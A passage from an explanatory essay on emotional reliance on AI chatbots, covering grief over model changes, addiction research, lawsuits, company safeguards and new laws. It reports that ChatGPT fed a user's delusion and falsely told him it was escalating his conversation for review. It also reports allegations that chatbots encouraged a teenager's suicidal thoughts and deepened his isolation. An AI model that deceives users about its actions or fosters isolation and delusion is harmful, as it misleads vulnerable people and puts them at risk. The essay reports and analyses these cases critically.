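The larger change on the Replika forum fits a finding reported by Harvard D3. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, whereas users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Some ChatGPT users are exceptions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examined how members of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners create companions on general-purpose chatbots, maintain them, and try to recover them after something goes wrong.

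Only some of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were grieving. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that posts were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment when their writers felt OpenAI had forced the change on them. The share expressing grief or attachment stayed between 13% and 17% regardless of how strongly people felt this. The sample was small, but it suggests that many objected as customers who had lost a choice. Others thought they had lost someone in particular, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users quoted in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* called the new model "mechanical" and "rigid".

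In a case study summarised by A11y Paradise, Anna Hollis, a doctoral researcher at Queen's University Belfast, corresponded for about five months with Andrea, an autistic businesswoman. Andrea's six-month relationship with a Replika companion had ended when a software update corrupted it. One person's messages can provide details of such a loss that a count of sad words would miss, but they can't establish how autistic users generally respond.

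Both companies partly reversed their decisions. Replika restored erotic role play for existing users in March 2023, and OpenAI soon let paying customers use GPT-4o again. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Grief over a chatbot is evidence that it mattered to someone, but not that it had replaced people. A man can mourn his dog without having neglected his friends for it. Knowing whom Andrea talked to before she had a companion and after she lost it would be more useful for measuring displacement.

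### Attachment and addiction

People who grieve for a chatbot, or can't stop using one, often call themselves attached or addicted, but psychologists use both words more strictly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

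In attachment theory, a lasting bond has four functions. A person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, draws on the relationship for the confidence to explore the world, and feels distress when they are apart. The Reddit posts are evidence of distress at separation, and Vera's venting to Teddy may be an example of turning to someone when distressed. A person may consult ChatGPT about spreadsheets thirty times a day without showing any of the four.

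Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it displace other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Displacement can therefore help make a habit an addiction, but it can easily happen without addiction. For example, a man who now asks ChatGPT the questions he used to ask his colleagues may be in complete control of his use.

The review doesn't rule out that some people are addicted. The researchers describe their set of studies as incomplete, and nobody can repeat their original search exactly because its records haven't survived. The studies also covered very different technologies, from remote-controlled robots and scripted chatbots to apps built on large language models. In one survey of students who used Replika, about 90% reported loneliness and about 90% felt moderately or highly supported by the app, so at least about 80% reported both. Replika may have comforted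 lonely students, kept them from other people, or done some of each.

Shen's team was more willing to call the problem addiction because users reported symptoms that matched established criteria. But the team relied on users' own accounts, and people who already believe they are addicted tend to describe their experiences in those terms. Their distress may be real even if a clinician would call it something else.

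Questionnaires have a related problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A bookkeeper who would struggle without ChatGPT at the end of the tax year could get a similar score to someone who can't get through the evening without it. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale is more precise. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial about how people react to losing a particular AI, notes that it measures emotional closeness separately from social substitution, or using AI in place of human contact. Researchers could therefore use it to identify people who feel close to an assistant but haven't replaced human contact with it.

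### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and presented itself as understanding him better than his own brother did. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court reply that November. It argued that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to contact crisis services or people he trusted.

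Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he withdrew from others and quit his school basketball team as he became absorbed in conversations with the company's chatbots. The company argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech, but the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused Sewell's death.

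Both complaints describe a boy who increasingly confided in a chatbot while the people who could have helped him knew less and less about how he was doing. Displacement could become acutely dangerous in this way. But withdrawing from friends and giving up a sport are also common signs of depression, which may lead a teenager to a chatbot in the first place. A complaint and the company's reply are also each only one side's account.

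Complete transcripts are better evidence of what an assistant did. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of their conversations. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation for review. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Brooks later sued, and OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

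The transcripts establish how the assistant fed the delusion, but not whether Brooks would have developed one without it. Research on chatbots and psychosis still consists largely of case reports and theory, according to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a review of the literature. Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be:

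1.2 billion × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 300,000 people a year

All of them would have been using ChatGPT around the time they became ill, even if it had no effect on anyone. This doesn't excuse what ChatGPT told Brooks, because an assistant can worsen an illness it didn't cause.

### What companies changed

Besides retraining models to flatter less, companies have tried reminders, age limits and written principles. In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. The reminders might help someone who has been role-playing all night, but there is little evidence that they lead anyone to see more of their friends. They also target long sessions, whereas in the deactivation experiment heavy daily users gained no more from giving up ChatGPT than light users did. Someone who asks ChatGPT a few short questions instead of asking colleagues may never trigger a reminder.

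Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. If the company can tell who is under 18, this reduces both the time teenagers can spend with the characters and the risk of a dangerous exchange. But teenagers could switch to ChatGPT or another app instead of spending that time with people, much as the adults who gave up Instagram spent the time on other apps.

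An assistant can refer someone in crisis to human help by giving them a telephone number or, more ambitiously, by helping them talk to a friend. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is accurate, more than 100 referrals were not enough, though one case can't show how often referrals succeed.

In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25 to design chatbots that would help users talk to other people. One participant had already told a chatbot how a certain person usually reacted to important conversations, then asked which words would avoid provoking them and how to end the conversation if necessary. Participants warned that a chatbot might treat every relationship alike, make people less inclined to give support in return, or leave the user with all the work of mending a relationship. The scenarios specified that users wanted help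 talking to people, not a substitute for them, so the study couldn't show how many would choose that kind of help. It also didn't test whether such help works.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means leaving people better able to make and carry out their own decisions. A model shows care by considering everyone its actions affect, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

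The agency principle is most relevant to the worry about judgement. If ChatGPT follows it, a woman who asks how to answer her brother might get both a draft and questions that help her decide. Care could matter more for relationships, since the brother is also affected. An October 2025 revision of the Spec had addressed displacement more directly. Its section on respecting users' real-world ties discouraged responses likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

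However, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case would be someone like Vera, who wants company every evening and has few ways to get it besides the assistant. If the assistant keeps suggesting that she call a friend, it may just remind her that her friends are abroad.

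In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) links to it. The feature might help someone notice that they now ask Claude about everything, though Claude has no record of whether they have stopped calling other people.

### What governments require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referral to crisis services. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 with similar rules on disclosure and suicide. It also requires companies to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors, and to make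 a reasonable effort to block sexually explicit material for them.

Three hours is long compared with ordinary use. At 38.5 minutes a day, the students in Hu's study would need nearly five days to reach it, and the count would presumably restart long before then. Cheng's experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to a machine won't do much about flattery either.

California has already decided to replace the rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. Maria Raine attended the event, holding a photograph of her son (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new version, undergo independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by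 default. If a child faces a credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, they must either notify a linked parent or offer a direct way to reach a crisis line. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) sets out these requirements. The measures Newsom signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

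Both Californian laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do. A system may qualify if it can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if its maker sells it for other purposes. So Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general assistants, although it exempts stand-alone voice assistants. Covering general assistants is sensible because many people who confide in AI use one.

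Turning off notifications removes one prompt to return to the chatbot. Turning off memory might keep a child from treating the chatbot as an old friend, but the case for it is weaker, because memory made little difference in Kirk's four-week trial with adults. The required risk assessments cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. They might not cover a child who gradually sees less of her friends but doesn't become seriously ill.

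In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that came closer to addressing displacement itself. They would have prohibited companies from designing humanlike AI services to replace social interaction, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Proving that a designer intended to replace social interaction would be difficult, though, particularly if the product was meant to save time and people stopped calling one another as a side effect. Italy fined one company, Replika's maker, €5 million in 2025, and Boles reports that the app remains banned there.

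The table sorts the main responses by the problem they mostly address.

| Response | Adopted or required by | Problem it mostly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | OpenAI; California for known minors, until Adam's Law replaces the rule | Displacement, through time spent with the chatbot |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | New York, California | Mistaken beliefs about the chatbot |
| Referral to crisis services | OpenAI, New York, California | Acute danger |
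| No open-ended chats for under-18s | Character.AI | Displacement and acute danger |
| Memory and notifications off by default for children | California, from July 2027 | Displacement, by giving children fewer reasons to return |
| Principle of supporting human agency | OpenAI | Loss of judgement |

Most of these responses concern companionship, emotional support or crises. None would do much about a Dot that rearranges the volunteers' shifts, or a daughter who gets her recipes from ChatGPT. It is hard to imagine a law that would, and few people would want one that made assistants refuse to give recipes.

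### Privacy, paternalism and the people left without support

Safeguards for children require companies to know who is a child. Under California's Adam's Law, a company must either establish each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. When someone uses an app, the phone's operating system can pass on their age bracket. For web browsers, proposed regulations would let companies estimate age from a face scan or check government identification, but not take the user's word for it. An adult who wants to ask about a sexually transmitted disease, as one person in the Elon survey did, might therefore have to show a company their face first. The proposals also allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, which would address much of this privacy concern if companies used them. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation,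 for any publicly available conversational AI service.

A teenager might hide suicidal thoughts from an assistant that could notify a parent, much as one person in the Elon survey hid them from a therapist. Adam's Law lets companies offer a crisis line instead, which gives the teenager more privacy, but the parent may never find out.

Adults can reasonably object when a company decides how much they should rely on its product. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for having an AI companion could harm them more than the companion does. The new Model Spec, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The assistant can raise that possibility, but shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The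 same approach could work for displacement. An assistant could ask whether a user has told her sister how she feels, and still help her if she doesn't want to.

Isolated people have the most to lose from a blunt rule. Taking Lani away from Rob would not have given him the lunch he wanted. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, expect rules that protect vulnerable users to end more relationships with chatbots, and found that no platform had deliberately designed for such endings. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists one paper's proposals, including advance notice, a gradual wind-down and readable copies of old chats. The paper also recommends helping users apply the social skills they have practised with a companion to friends, family or a local community. Its evidence came mainly from English-language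 Reddit posts, so it largely leaves out people who lost a companion and told nobody.
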